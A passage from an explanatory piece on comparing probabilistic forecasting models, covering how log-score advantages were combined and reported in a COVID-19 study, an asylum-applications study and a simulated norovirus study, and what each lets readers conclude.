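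This ratio covers all 72 counts together. Per count, the advantage is only 0.018 to 0.036 nats, or 2 to 4 per cent more probability. The median asylum gain of 0.185 per count is at least five times as large. To compare a joint ratio with an average single-unit ratio, one must first divide the joint ratio by the number of counts.

The joint score matters in this simulation because varying infectiousness makes districts and age groups more likely to have high counts together, without changing the expected number of cases. If the two models had the same parameters, their mean forecasts would therefore have the same squared error. A sum of single-unit log scores would reflect the extra spread but not the dependence between units.

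The intervals are for the average over data sets, so they do not measure how reliable a single comparison would be. The standard deviation between data sets is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, times the standard error. If the range from 3.6 to 13.2 is one 95 per cent interval, the differences for single data sets had a standard deviation of about 4.7 nats around a mean of 1.9. If those differences are roughly normal, the full model would score lower than the reduced one in about a third of data sets, even in its best scenario.

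The full model could have a higher log score and still estimate its parameters poorly. In the same scenario, its 90 per cent intervals for the variation in infectiousness contained the true value in only 2 per cent of data sets. Moran and colleagues attribute the low coverage in scenarios with high variation to the difficulty of separating the two sources of overdispersion. Different combinations of the two can give similar forecasts, so the forecasts can be good even when the individual estimates are not. About 4 per cent of all the full model's fits also failed a standard check on the sampling, but none of the simpler models' fits did.

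### What readers can conclude from each study

The three studies publish different parts of the evidence.

| | COVID-19 | Asylum applications | Simulated norovirus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | New mixture model | Simple random-walk model | Existing model without varying infectiousness |
| Sign favouring the new model | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Scores combined over | Regions, for each date | 100 dates, for each country | 72 counts jointly, then 200 data sets |
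| Results published as | Charts | Numbers for the best model | Charts with intervals |
| Measure of chance | None | None | Standard error over data sets |

The COVID-19 charts show when each model did better, but readers cannot use them to calculate the average advantage or test it. The Diebold–Mariano test needs only the weekly totals, so publishing the 34 totals for each rival model would have let readers do both. The charts also show only national totals, so readers cannot see which prefectures accounted for the differences.

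From the asylum tables, an official in Greece can see that the best model's log score gain was large at all three horizons and that its upper-tail gain was also large. The tables don't show whether the gain came from many months or just one, or whether the selected model would keep its lead on new data.

The simulation by Moran and colleagues provides the best measure of the role of chance, and it is the only comparison that can explain why one model won, because the models differ in known ways and the data come from a known process. But that process was the full model, so the full model had the right form in every scenario. The simulation shows how large the full model's advantage can be if infectiousness varies as that model assumes, but it does not show that the full model forecasts real outbreaks better. Moran and colleagues did fit both models to the Berlin data, but they compared the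 parameter estimates and not the forecasts.
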